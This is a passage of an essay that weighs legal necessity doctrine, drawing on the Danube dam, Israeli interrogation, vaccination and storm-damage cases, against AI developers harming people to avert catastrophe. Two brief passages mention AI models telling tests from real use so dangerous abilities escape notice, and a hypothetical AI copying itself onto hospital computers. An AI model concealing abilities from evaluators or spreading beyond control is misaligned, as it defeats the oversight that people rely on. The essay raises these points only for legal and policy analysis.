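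When talks failed, Czechoslovakia built a substitute dam on its own territory, and in October 1992 it diverted between 80 and 90 per cent of the Danube's water. Czechoslovakia split into two states the following January, and Slovakia took over the dispute. Slovakia and Hungary then asked the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, to settle it.

The judges held, by fourteen votes to one, that Hungary had not been entitled to abandon the works. They also held that Czechoslovakia had broken the treaty by diverting the river, and that each state owed the other compensation.

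### A peril that is certain but far off

The judges readily accepted that the region's natural environment was an essential interest of Hungary's, but they rejected its plea because it had not established the necessary peril. They held that the damage need not have happened yet, since a peril is a risk, but that the state must have established the risk by the time it acted. The "mere apprehension" of a possible danger was not enough. They took imminence to mean immediacy or proximity, which goes far beyond possibility.

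The judges then accepted that a long-term peril can count as imminent once a state establishes that, however far off, it is no less "certain and inevitable". A state that can show this may act years ahead. New York's choice-of-evils statute is stricter, because it requires an injury that is about to occur.

By "inevitable", the judges must have meant inevitable unless the state acts, since nobody can avert something that is bound to happen. "Certain" is harder to interpret. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) later set a softer standard, under which some uncertainty about the future does not defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A state therefore does not need perfect foresight, but its plea would still fail if informed people merely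 suspected the danger.

Hungary's own scientists had weakened its case. In June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences called the risk of building the system as planned unacceptable, but said that it lacked adequate knowledge of the consequences and could not say that harm was certain. It added that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were complete. Both governments gave the court extensive scientific evidence, and the judges declined to decide whose was better. They noted that the danger from the Nagymaros reservoir depended on how much the plant ran in peak mode, and that the two governments had never settled the operating rules.

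The Academy's five years of monitoring illustrate a problem with the test. The evidence that might have satisfied the judges would have existed only after engineers had finished the project Hungary feared.

### Gravel, water treatment and Hungary's own part

The judges considered the threat to Budapest's wells more serious and more pressing than the other dangers. But dredging for building materials had already deepened the riverbed there before 1980, so the danger did not come entirely from the project. Hungary could also have responded without abandoning the dam, by regularly adding gravel to the river to replace what the current carried off, or by treating river water to make it drinkable. The judges did not think the higher cost of these measures decided the matter.

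Further upstream, Hungary controlled a dam on its own soil and could have sent more water down the old riverbed, though it would have received a smaller share of the electricity. Negotiations were also under way, and at the end of October 1989 Czechoslovakia offered to sign an agreement limiting or excluding peak operation, provided Hungary resumed preparatory work on closing the riverbed.

Hungary would have lost even if it had proved the peril, because the judges found that it had "helped, by act or omission to bring it about". It had signed the treaty after many scientific studies, and had asked for the work to be sped up only three months before it suspended the works at Nagymaros. This own-fault limit is much stricter than the Model Penal Code's, under which the man who recklessly started a fire could still burn one property to save the rest.

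### The dissenting judge

Only the Hungarian judge supported Hungary on this question. Herczegh (1997), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Herczegh*, took a grave peril to be one with a strong likelihood of extensive damage, and argued that the threat to the wells met even the majority's definition of imminence. Dams in Austria had already deprived the river of sediment and eroded its bed near Bratislava, as Slovakia's own pleadings acknowledged. He argued that a dam at Nagymaros would also erode the riverbed above Budapest, and that the wells would certainly lose water, though nobody could say how much or whether the loss would take five years or ten.

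In his view the majority's reasoning meant that Hungary should have finished the dam and waited for the wells to dry up. He doubted that gravel would have helped, because the two branches of the river around the island with the wells were together a kilometre wide and ran for 70 kilometres. He also thought the ruling on Hungary's own contribution was perverse, since continuing to build, the only alternative to stopping, would have made the emergency worse.

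Herczegh was right that the test should be when the last chance to prevent the damage runs out, which may be long before the damage itself. A state that had to wait until its wells were about to fail would miss that chance. But he conceded that Budapest's residents could have drunk treated river water, though at enormous expense. Hungary therefore had another way to protect them, and its plea failed on that point even if the erosion was certain.

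His argument about Hungary's own contribution was stronger. Anyone who starts a dangerous project has contributed to the danger, so a rule that denies them the defence when they stop gives them a reason to carry on. The rule makes more sense against someone who wants to injure a stranger to contain a danger he created. Hungary's plea fell between these cases, because stopping work at Nagymaros also imposed losses on Czechoslovakia. Hungary accepted that it would have to pay for those losses whatever the judges decided.

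Nobody built the dam at Nagymaros. By 1997 both governments had given up peak operation, and the judges saw no point in ordering Hungary to build it. Hungary therefore kept the wells it had feared the dam would damage, even though it lost its necessity plea. But its breach also led Czechoslovakia to divert the Danube, and the water in the old bed dropped sharply, which was one of the things Hungary had wanted to prevent. Anyone who breaks an obligation in order to avert a danger has to allow for how the other side will respond, and this includes a state or company that hopes to make AI safer by acting alone.

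### What experts think about an AI catastrophe

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares made the boldest case that the danger is near. They claim that if anybody builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. *AI 2027*, published that April by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes month by month how AI systems might overtake human researchers in 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone around 2030. The scenario is not a proof, and some of its authors thought at the time that later dates were more likely.

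In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to develop modern AI, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. In the Danube case, by contrast, the judges had wanted proof of danger before they would excuse Hungary for stopping work.

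The forecasting record also gives some reason for alarm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median specialist expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an unusually good forecasting record, expected it in 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Misjudging the speed of progress doesn't mean the forecasters were wrong about extinction, but people who expected decades of warning should now be less sure they will get it.

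Estimates of the danger vary widely. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median specialist at 3 per cent. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the median answer was a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that he put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed such fears as nonsense.

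Hinton's upper figure is about fifty times the superforecasters', and it covers a shorter period. These numbers are all estimates. The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, the survey reached people who publish on machine learning rather than people who study catastrophes, and people who sign public statements are self-selected.

The nearest equivalent to the Hungarian Academy's report is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired and experts nominated by some thirty governments helped to prepare. The January 2025 edition described experts as deeply divided over whether people will lose control of AI systems. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the result would be so severe.

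### What proof a court would need

Suppose a state broke a trade treaty by seizing a shipment of computer chips, and said it had done so to prevent an AI catastrophe. It could easily show an essential interest, the survival of its population. On the present evidence, it would fail to show a grave and imminent peril. Neither a 5 per cent chance nor Hinton's 20 per cent makes a catastrophe certain or inevitable, and neither would be a strong likelihood even on Herczegh's reading. The state's opponents would quote the safety report against it, as Slovakia could quote the Academy against Hungary.

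The claim made by Yudkowsky and Soares fits the legal test better than those percentages do. They say that harm is certain once somebody builds superhuman AI and that only its date is unknown, as Herczegh said of the dams. If they could establish this, a catastrophe twenty years away might count as imminent. But Herczegh could point to dams upstream that had already eroded the same river, while Yudkowsky and Soares have no earlier case to examine because nobody has built a superhuman AI.

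The evidence would have to be indirect. A state might use replicated experiments to show that every known way of controlling AI systems fails as they become more capable, and explain why new methods would fail too. It would also have to show that somebody was going to build a system capable enough to be dangerous. Admissions by developers would help, as Slovakia's pleadings helped Herczegh, because a party that stands to lose by an admission has little reason to exaggerate. A tally of worried experts would count for much less, since the judges in the Danube case had evidence from eminent scientists on both sides and did not choose between them.

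Experiments may not settle the matter. The 2026 edition of the safety report found that it had become more common for AI models to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. This makes a clean test result weaker evidence that a system is safe, but not evidence that it is dangerous. The state pleading necessity has the burden of proof, so this uncertainty would count against it.

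An AI developer would have a harder case than Hungary, because Hungary cited a danger as its reason to stop building, while a developer that accepts present harm cites one as its reason to continue. The developer would therefore have to show both that the catastrophe is coming and that its own work makes it less likely. It would also have to explain why it could not protect people by more expensive means, since the judges did not accept the higher cost of treating river water as an excuse for Hungary. If these rules applied to companies, the developer's part in creating the danger would defeat the plea under both draft Article 33 and Article 25.

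### Waiting until it is too late

Hungary also relied on the precautionary principle when it tried to end the treaty in 1992. The usual version holds that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against it. The same reasoning supports an objection to applying the judges' test to AI, since proof that AI would cause extinction may not come until the extinction happens. A city whose wells fail can treat river water instead, but extinction could not be reversed.

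Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a one in ten chance that a catastrophe will at some point become unavoidable, and that convincing proof would come in time in only half of those cases. A government that waits for proof leaves a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. A government that acts now removes the danger, if its action works, but nine times out of ten it will injure people to prevent something that was never going to happen. On expected value, acting now is better whenever the catastrophe is more than nineteen times as bad as the injuries. The death of eight billion people would far exceed that threshold for almost any injury a government would consider.

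The judges wrote that protecting the environment requires vigilance and prevention, because damage to it is often irreversible, and they told both states to look afresh at the effects of the Gabčíkovo plant. But they treated this as a duty for the two governments to carry out together under the treaty. Although a state may study a danger, negotiate about it and spend money on reducing it without proving that it is certain, it needs that proof to justify breaking its obligations to others.

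The same reply works for AI. A government that fears a catastrophe can pass a law to test systems, license developers or halt projects on its own territory. It doesn't have to plead necessity to do this, so it doesn't have to wait for certainty. It needs proof of the danger only if it wants to do something that would otherwise wrong people, such as knowingly letting a faulty system put them in jail because the income pays for safety research. Precaution is also a poor argument for doing that, because it normally requires restraint from whoever creates a risk, and here the harm would fall on people who did not create it.

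Precaution also does not favour the developer over the protester who blocks its doors. Both can use the nineteen-to-one calculation, and both assume that their own action would work.

This reply is weakest where lawful measures have run out. A small country that hosts no AI company cannot affect the danger through its own laws, and large countries may refuse to negotiate. If it could reasonably believe that its last chance to prevent a catastrophe would come before conclusive proof did, a requirement of certainty would prevent it from acting in time. The standard should then depend partly on what the country proposes to do. Strong but disputed evidence might be enough to justify breaking a trade agreement and paying compensation for the loss. Injuring people who have no say in the decision should require much stronger evidence, because they will have been hurt for nothing if the country is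 wrong.

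## Emergency defence or standing policy: Israeli interrogations and compulsory vaccination

A government can avoid having to plead necessity by passing a law before it acts. Israel's security service instead let its interrogators use force on suspects under internal directives for about twelve years. When detainees challenged the directives, the government defended them by citing the necessity defence in the criminal code.

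Israel's security service, now called the Israel Security Agency and often known as the Shin Bet, questions people suspected of terrorism. In 1987 a government commission led by a retired judge, Moshe Landau, concluded that an interrogator trying to save lives could use "a moderate degree of physical pressure" and plead necessity if prosecuted. Ministers approved conditions for using such pressure, which stayed secret, and interrogators had to get permission from senior officers. Seven petitions against this system reached the Supreme Court, five of them on behalf of individual detainees. Nine judges decided them together on 6 September 1999 in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel*.

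### The methods and the ticking bomb

The government offered to describe its methods only in a closed hearing. The petitioners objected, so the judges worked from the detainees' accounts, which the government mostly did not dispute. Interrogators shook suspects by the upper body so hard that their heads and necks swung back and forth. One man had died after being shaken, from what the government called an extremely rare complication. Suspects waiting for questioning sat for hours on a low chair that tilted forward, with their hands tied behind them, a sack over their heads and loud music playing. Some had to crouch on their toes for five minutes at a time, and some went without sleep for long periods.

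The danger was real. Terrorist attacks had killed 121 people and injured 707 in less than two and a half years. One petitioner had helped bomb a Tel Aviv café, killing three women. After the service broke up his group and questioned its members, a second bomb of the same type turned up in his village.

The government's main argument used the case of a ticking bomb, in which the service has arrested a man who knows where a bomb is hidden. The bomb will soon go off and kill or injure scores of people, and nobody can defuse it without his help. The government said that an interrogator who shook this man would commit no crime, because the necessity defence would cover him. It added that society ought to encourage such an act, so his superiors should be free to tell him in advance when he may do it.

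The judges asked the petitioners about the ticking bomb scenario and got different answers. Some said interrogators must never use such methods, whatever the consequences. Others accepted that a real ticking bomb might justify them, but pointed out that the service also used them when there was no bomb and argued that only a complete ban would prevent this.

### Why a defence is not a power

President Aharon Barak, who wrote the judgment, accepted much of the government's argument. He was prepared to assume that an interrogator on trial could plead necessity in a ticking-bomb case. He also read the statute's phrase "immediately necessary" as describing the act and not the danger. The defence could therefore cover a bomb set to explode in a few weeks, if the danger was certain to materialise and there was no other way to prevent it. The judges in the Danube case had said something similar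 two years earlier about distant but inevitable perils.

Barak rejected the argument that because an interrogator might have a necessity defence, his superiors could issue directives authorising the same methods. Necessity, he wrote, concerns a person who makes "an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event". It can relieve that person of criminal liability, but it does not authorise anyone to infringe another person's rights. Israeli officials need a statute for that, and the only relevant statute gave the service the same power to question suspects as the police. The service could handcuff a suspect for the interrogators' safety, and he might lose some sleep during an urgent interrogation, but it could not tie him up in a painful position or keep him awake in order to break him. All nine judges agreed that the directives were unlawful.

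Mordechai Kremnitzer and Re'em Segev, whom Barak quoted, explained that the law leaves emergencies to a defence because nobody can write accurate rules for unforeseen situations. When a situation is familiar and likely to recur, that reason disappears, and the rules should be worked out beforehand and applied to everyone alike.

The law may acquit an interrogator who shook a suspect, but it does not follow that it may authorise the shaking in advance, even if the act was right. A directive covers everyone whom interrogators will ever take for such a suspect, including those they are wrong about. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in five of the suspects picked out under a directive knows about an attack. Whoever signs the directive has decided that interrogators will shake four people who know nothing for every one who knows something. This might be defensible if the attacks were terrible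 enough, but it is a different decision from the interrogator's, and he is in no position to make it. It depends on error rates, on how the service trains its staff, and on what happens to an institution that uses force every week. Even if necessity justifies an interrogator's act, it does so because of the circumstances of that act, which the author of a general rule cannot know.

The English judges in the conjoined twins case used necessity to permit an operation beforehand, which seems to conflict with Barak's view that this could not be done. But they were ruling on one operation, after hearing medical evidence and lawyers for both sides. The Israeli government was asking for a power that its officials would use on future suspects without a judge hearing from them first.

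Barak left the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to decide whether to pass a statute authorising interrogators in general to use physical means, and took no position on whether it should. An interrogator who followed such a statute would have a separate defence, that the law had authorised him. The statute would have to serve a proper purpose and restrict liberty no more than necessary. Barak had also written that the bans on torture and on cruel or degrading treatment are absolute, so it is hard to see how much such a statute could have allowed.

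Justice Yaakov Kedmi agreed that the directives were illegal but worried about future bombings. He thought the state's duty to protect its citizens gave it authority in a real emergency, and he proposed suspending the judgment for a year. During that year, the service could use exceptional methods in ticking-bomb cases with the Attorney General's explicit approval, while the Knesset considered the matter. None of his colleagues joined him. The Knesset later passed its first statute on the service's powers, but dropped a clause on interrogation methods that had appeared in earlier drafts.

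### From a hidden bomb to hidden rifles

Barak had allowed the Attorney General to draw up guidelines on when not to prosecute an interrogator who claimed necessity. Elyakim Rubinstein, the Attorney General, issued them seven weeks after the judgment. He would consider not prosecuting where an interrogator had needed vital information to prevent a concrete danger, had no reasonable alternative and had used reasonable means. He would also look at who had approved the act and how they had supervised and documented it. Rubinstein suggested that the service write its own rules for consulting senior officers, which it did in secret.

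In 2007 the service arrested As'ad Abu Ghosh, whom it suspected of making explosives for Hamas in Nablus. When ordinary questioning failed, his interrogators consulted their superiors and then used what the judges called "pressure techniques". Abu Ghosh said they slammed him against walls, forced his body into painful positions and threatened his family, but the government disputed part of this account. He told them about a bomb laboratory on his roof, and later named a man to whom he had given an explosive vest. A little over two weeks after his interrogation, the service found the vest in central Tel Aviv.

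The Attorney General decided against a criminal investigation of the interrogators, and three judges of the Supreme Court of Israel upheld his decision in *Abu Ghosh v. Attorney General* (2017). They confirmed that necessity could never excuse torture but found that Abu Ghosh had not proved that he was tortured. They also held that the interrogators had not turned an emergency decision into a policy by consulting their superiors. In *‘Pressure Techniques’ and Oversight of Shin Bet Interrogations*, the law professor Elena Chachko (2017) notes that the judges added that the interrogators could have used these methods even if they had not been convinced that he knew about this particular vest. She thinks this passage reads more like an authorisation than an excuse.

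The Supreme Court of Israel's *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018) went further. The security service believed that Firas Tbeish knew where his Hamas network kept more than ten weapons, and that the network planned to use them in an attack, but did not know when. After he denied everything for several days, interrogators used undisclosed "special means" on him in September 2012. Tbeish said they had punched him and shaken him until he passed out. The interrogators denied most of this, and the judges, who saw secret evidence that his lawyers did not, found his account unproven. Tbeish gave information that led to a large number of weapons, and another suspect then admitted planning a kidnapping.

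Justice Yosef Elron held that the intention to use the hidden weapons was a sufficient danger, even without a date for their use. Justice Isaac Amit accepted that the case was not a classic ticking bomb but thought the defence still applied. Between 1999 and 2018, the danger that could support the defence expanded from a bomb about to explode to a store of rifles that somebody would probably use.

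Tbeish also attacked the guidelines, arguing that they amounted to advance authority. Elron answered that Barak had forbidden general instructions given in advance, whereas the guidelines dealt with consultation in real time about one suspect. He saw no sense in making an interrogator decide alone when his superiors had more experience and could be prosecuted if they approved something unreasonable. Amit added that an interrogator seldom has all the available intelligence and that senior officers usually restrain him. Justice David Mintz found the petitioners' argument somewhat attractive but thought that an act could be immediate without being spontaneous, which left time to consult superiors.

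These are good arguments for consultation, and Chachko (2018), in *Tabish v. Attorney General and the Legal Framework Governing Physical Coercion*, agrees that forbidding it would make no sense. She also reports that the service has used such methods much less since the 1999 judgment, so the judgment did restrain it. But she concludes that necessity has become a "de-facto authorization", partly because the same judgment prohibited permits while inviting the Attorney General to publish the conditions for escaping prosecution. In his guidelines, the Attorney General says he cannot tell interrogators in advance to exceed their powers, only tell himself which acts he may later treat as necessary, but this difference cannot mean much to an interrogator who has read them.

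Other critics are harsher. Lawfare's *Back to the 'Ticking Bomb' Doctrine* says the ban on advance authority "appears almost meaningless" when interrogators have a procedure to follow and none has ever been prosecuted. Ben-Natan (2019), in *Revise Your Syllabi*, argues that the guidelines relieve interrogators of personal responsibility and turn necessity from a criminal defence into a principle of government. In November 2025 the UN Committee Against Torture (2025) still criticised Israel for letting officials use the defence to escape punishment for unlawful force in interrogations, and for keeping the "special means" secret.

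The critics have the stronger argument. Barak's scheme differed from a permit because the interrogator could be put on trial, so he had to be sure enough of the danger to risk his freedom. By the end of 2018 detainees had made hundreds of complaints, but Chachko could find only one criminal investigation, into a sexual assault. A defence that officials can count on works as permission, but without the protections that a statute would have to provide for the people they hurt, such as published limits and a debate in parliament.

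### Five dollars for refusing a vaccine

In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) the US Supreme Court considered a harm that legislators had authorised beforehand. Smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in early 1902, and across the river in Boston the epidemic of 1901 to 1903 infected 1,596 people and killed 270 of them. State law let a town's board of health require vaccination when it thought public safety demanded it. On 27 February the Cambridge board ordered every resident who had not been successfully vaccinated in the previous five years to get a free vaccination. Henning Jacobson, a Lutheran pastor, refused, saying that a childhood vaccination had made him seriously ill and that one of his sons had also reacted badly. A court fined him five dollars, the penalty the law set for any adult who refused.

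The legislators were imposing a real risk. A few months earlier, nine children in Camden, New Jersey, had died of tetanus after vaccination, and many people blamed contaminated vaccine.

The Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that the liberty protected by the Constitution does not free people from every restraint, and that a community may defend itself against an epidemic. He pointed out that a country may conscript a man and make him risk being shot. Jacobson had wanted to present evidence that vaccination was useless and dangerous. Harlan knew that some doctors thought so, but held that choosing between medical theories was a job for legislators, not for a court or jury.

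Harlan also wrote that judges should strike down a health law that has no real or substantial connection with public health, or that is "a plain, palpable invasion of rights". They may also step in when officials apply a valid law arbitrarily or go far beyond what safety requires. He did not read the statute as applying to an adult who could show that vaccination would seriously damage his health or probably kill him, but Jacobson's childhood illness did not show that he was unfit for vaccination as an adult.

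Judges divided over *Jacobson* during the Covid-19 pandemic. In a 2020 case about limits on worship, Justice Neil Gorsuch complained that other judges had stretched a modest decision too far. In 2021 a federal appeal court relied on it to let Indiana University require its students to be vaccinated. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a federal rule requiring about 84 million workers to be vaccinated or tested weekly, because Congress had not plainly given the workplace safety agency that power. On the same day it allowed a vaccination rule for staff at hospitals that take federal money, because it found that Congress had authorised the health department to set such conditions. The Court decided both cases on what Congress had authorised, although the danger was the same.

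### What legislators may decide

*Jacobson* supports the view that present AI harm can be worth accepting. The judges who convicted Dudley and Stephens would not let a private person decide that someone else must suffer for the greater number, but legislators regularly make such decisions. They set speed limits knowing that a lower limit would save lives, and they order vaccination knowing that a few people will react badly. So the law does not always forbid harming some people to protect more. A legislature that took AI catastrophe seriously could, within constitutional limits, let developers scan private conversations for signs that someone was using a chatbot to make a biological weapon, even though the scans would wrongly flag some innocent people.

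Harlan did not ask whether smallpox was certain to reach Jacobson, so a legislature can act without the kind of proof that Hungary lacked. It can also prepare for emergencies that move too fast for debate. The Massachusetts law was already in force when smallpox came, and it let the local board decide when the danger was serious enough to require vaccination. The claim that AI is developing too quickly for parliaments is a good argument for passing such a law early, but a poor one for letting companies decide.

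The vaccination law was appealing partly because the people who bore the risk were also the people it protected. Boston had about 560,000 inhabitants, so roughly one in 2,000 died in the epidemic. Even if the vaccine had killed one person in 100,000, most people would have been safer taking it. The burden also fell on nearly everyone, including legislators and their families, and an adult who refused vaccination could pay five dollars instead. A man arrested because of a false match has no such choice. He is also unlikely to be a legislator, because police do not search for suspects evenly across the population.

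*Buck v. Bell* (1927), the worst sequel to *Jacobson*, shows what happens when these features are missing. The Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law for sterilising people in state institutions whom officials considered mentally defective. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes cited only *Jacobson* in support, writing that its principle was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". States sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws of this kind. Virginia's law was a proper statute with hearings and a right of appeal, but its burden fell entirely on people whose votes the legislators did not need and whose position they did not expect to share. A legislative vote therefore cannot settle who may be made to suffer. Germany's Constitutional Court reached a similar conclusion on grounds of human dignity when it struck down the airliner law.

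The objection is more serious for AI than it was for smallpox, because an American or Chinese law would affect people in countries that had no part in passing it. A parliament can reasonably claim to have weighed the interests of its own citizens, but hardly those of people in Kenya who label violent videos for an American company.

### A company's continuing practice

The developer that keeps selling the police an unreliable face-recognition system resembles the Israeli security service more than a single interrogator. It has measured the error rate, signed contracts and drawn up a sales plan, so it can expect more wrongful arrests even though it doesn't know who will be arrested. If necessity could not support directives about interrogating a small number of suspects believed to know of bombs, it is unlikely to support a plan to keep selling this system.

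The comparison is imperfect because Barak's judgment depended partly on the rule that officials may infringe someone's liberty only if a statute lets them, whereas a company may do whatever the law does not forbid. If selling the system is legal, the company does not need the necessity defence, and the Israeli cases do not apply to it. But it is then relying on the legislators' silence, which may mean only that they never considered the matter. The Massachusetts legislature, by contrast, had discussed vaccination and set a fine for refusing it. The company can therefore say that its sales are lawful, but not that the public has accepted the arrests in order to prevent a catastrophe.

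Where the developer does break a law, such as a privacy statute or a safety rule, Barak's other reason applies in full, because it concerns the defence itself, whoever raises it. The defence exists for events that nobody could have planned for, but the developer has had time to plan and could have asked the legislature for an exemption. It may have chosen not to ask because it expected a refusal, and under the Model Penal Code a court would then ask whether legislators had already made their opposition plain.

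In a real emergency, by contrast, a court should hear the plea of necessity. Suppose engineers discover one night that an AI system has copied itself onto a hospital's computers and is about to spread further, and they break into the hospital's network to delete it. They are in the same position as the interrogator in the ticking-bomb case. If their employer then wrote a manual for such break-ins and hired staff to carry them out, it would be harder to call the next break-in an improvised reaction. The sensible course after the first emergency would be to take the problem to a legislature, as Barak expected the Israeli government to do.

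Most large AI companies already have written procedures under which senior staff decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Like the consultations that Elron approved, these procedures bring in people who know more and leave a record, but the people consulted have a stake in the decision. The officers whom the Israeli interrogators consulted worked for the same service and wanted the same information, and executives who approve a release usually gain from it. Elron could at least point out that the Attorney General and an inspector in the Ministry of Justice reviewed complaints afterwards, although these reviews never led to a trial. A company that defends a known harm by citing its own review board is offering a weaker safeguard than the Israeli system, which critics already regard as a rubber stamp.

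An independent body would also need the evidence. The Israeli judges examined the service's secret files without the detainees' lawyers present, so they heard only one side's explanation of why the danger was real. A company's claim that its lead lowers the risk of catastrophe would also rest on confidential material, such as unpublished test results and guesses about competitors. The body would need to let someone with access to the same material argue against the claim.

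### What AI laws permit

No AI law in force in 2026 appears to allow a developer to injure people now because doing so makes an AI catastrophe less likely. The main laws instead impose duties on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It defines catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The Act contains no exemption for harm done while reducing such risks.

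The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) authorises one present AI harm, the use of face recognition, to prevent other dangers. The Act generally bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, but makes exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, tracing suspects in serious cases, and preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. A member state that wants to use the exceptions must first pass its own detailed law. The police must weigh the seriousness, probability and scale of the harm they hope to prevent against the consequences for everyone the cameras would affect. They also need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, except in urgent cases, when they may start without it but must apply within twenty-four hours. If the application fails, they must stop and delete the results.

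This is close to an expected-value calculation, and legislators have written it into a statute. They could do that because they also decided who may make the calculation, for which purposes, and who checks it. The twenty-four-hour rule allows for a ticking-bomb case without letting the emergency procedure become the normal one. But no European legislator has listed preventing an AI catastrophe among the permitted purposes, and the Act does not authorise the companies that sell the cameras to make the calculation.

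Two other provisions of the Act relax the rules for developers. A national authority may allow a high-risk system to be used before the usual safety assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life, but only for a limited time and while the assessment continues. The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, where developers test systems under official supervision. Developers who keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaches of the Act, but they remain liable for any damage they cause to others.

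## Justified harm that must be paid for: Vincent v. Lake Erie

Civil law, under which people sue one another over their losses, often treats whether an act was permitted separately from who must pay for the damage, as the European sandbox rule does. Most people would expect the walker in the blizzard to pay for the cabin door but would not want her punished.

Arguments about AI tend to leave out who should bear the losses from present harms. Even if a developer could prove that a harm was necessary to prevent a catastrophe, it would not follow that the people harmed should bear the loss.

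### The ship at the dock

On 27 November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm blew up from the north-east. By the time the crew finished, at about ten that night, the wind had reached fifty miles an hour. They signalled for a tug, but none could come. They kept the ship tied up and replaced ropes as they frayed or broke, sometimes with thicker ones. The waves repeatedly lifted the ship and threw her against the dock.

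The dock's owners sued for $1,200, and a jury put the damage at $500. The Minnesota Supreme Court's majority in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910) found that the crew had shown good judgment, since trying to leave would have been very unwise and the dock would have been safe in any storm they could have expected. The shipowner still had to pay the $500, because the crew had deliberately "preserved the ship at the expense of the dock". Writing for the majority, Justice O'Brien compared the shipowner to a starving man who takes food. The man does nothing immoral, but he should pay for the food when he can. O'Brien also reasoned that if the crew had tied up the ship with a valuable cable lying on the dock, nobody would doubt that they owed the cable's owner its price.

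O'Brien added that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and driven her against the dock. He distinguished damage done by the storm from damage the crew chose to let happen. A developer whose system fails in a way nobody could have foreseen is like the owner of the disabled ship, while one that has measured its product's error rate and keeps selling the product is more like the crew who tied on another rope.

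Justice Lewis, joined by Justice Jaggard, dissented. He thought the damage was an unavoidable accident for which nobody was at fault. He pointed out that on the majority's reasoning the shipowner would have owed nothing if the first ropes had held, and he could not see why replacing them should matter. He was right that it should not matter. But a crew who leave the first ropes in place when they could cast off have also chosen to save the ship at the dock's expense, which is a reason to make the shipowner pay in both cases.

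Lewis's better argument was that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with shipowners to use it takes the risk that a storm will trap a ship there. A dock owner can set his fees to cover that risk. An AI developer might use this argument against a customer who had accepted its terms, but a man the police arrest because of a false match has no contract with the company that made the software.

### Shelter in a storm

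In *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam* (1908), two years before *Vincent*, the Vermont Supreme Court considered whether a dock owner may turn a ship away. Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children in November 1904 when a violent storm came up. He tied his sloop to a dock on Putnam's island, and Putnam's servant untied it. According to Ploof, the storm drove the sloop ashore and wrecked it, and his family were thrown into the lake and injured. The court held that, if this was true, Putnam was liable, because necessity had given Ploof a right to use the dock. A jury later found for Ploof, and the same court upheld the verdict in 1910.

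O'Brien thought that if Ploof's sloop had stayed and damaged the dock, Ploof would have had to pay. Under the two cases, an owner must let the visitor stay, and the visitor must pay for any damage.

If a developer could rely on private necessity as Ploof did, the people it harmed would have no right to stop it, and a city council that banned police face recognition would be like the servant who untied the rope. Few people would accept that. Ploof needed the dock only for one storm, and his family were in immediate danger.

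The Vermont judges also discussed *Mouse's Case*, a seventeenth-century English decision that helps the developer more. A ferryman was taking forty-seven passengers from Gravesend to London when a storm threatened to sink his barge. One passenger threw another's casket overboard. The judges held that he owed nothing, since in such a storm each person must bear his own loss to save lives. The case differs from *Vincent* because the shipowner had saved his own property, whereas the passenger had helped to save everyone on the barge, including the casket's owner. The developer can similarly argue that the people it harms would also die in an AI catastrophe.

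If the ferryman had overloaded the barge, however, the casket's owner could have made him pay. Developers who helped to create the danger of an AI catastrophe are in the ferryman's position, not the passenger's. In criminal law, fault in creating the danger can remove a defence altogether. Here it decides who pays, so it gives no one a reason to let the barge sink.

### The house in the path of the fire

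On 24 December 1849, as a fire spread through San Francisco, John Geary had a house and store belonging to Pascal Surocco and others blown up with gunpowder to stop it. Geary was the alcalde, the chief magistrate under the Mexican system of town government. The owners had still been carrying out their goods. They sued him for $65,000 and won $7,500, but the California Supreme Court reversed the award in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853).

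Chief Justice Murray held that a person who destroys a building in good faith, and under apparent necessity, to stop a city fire is not personally liable. The house would have been lost anyway, because the fire reached the site within minutes and burned beyond it. The goods inside were a harder matter, because the owners could have saved more of them with more time. Murray reasoned that if rescuers had to pay for such goods, they would too often wait while the owners emptied the building, and then blow it up too late.

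American lawyers call Geary's defence public necessity, because he acted to protect the town. The crew of the *Reynolds* acted from private necessity, to protect their employer's ship. Under the usual rule, only those who act from private necessity must pay for the damage they cause.

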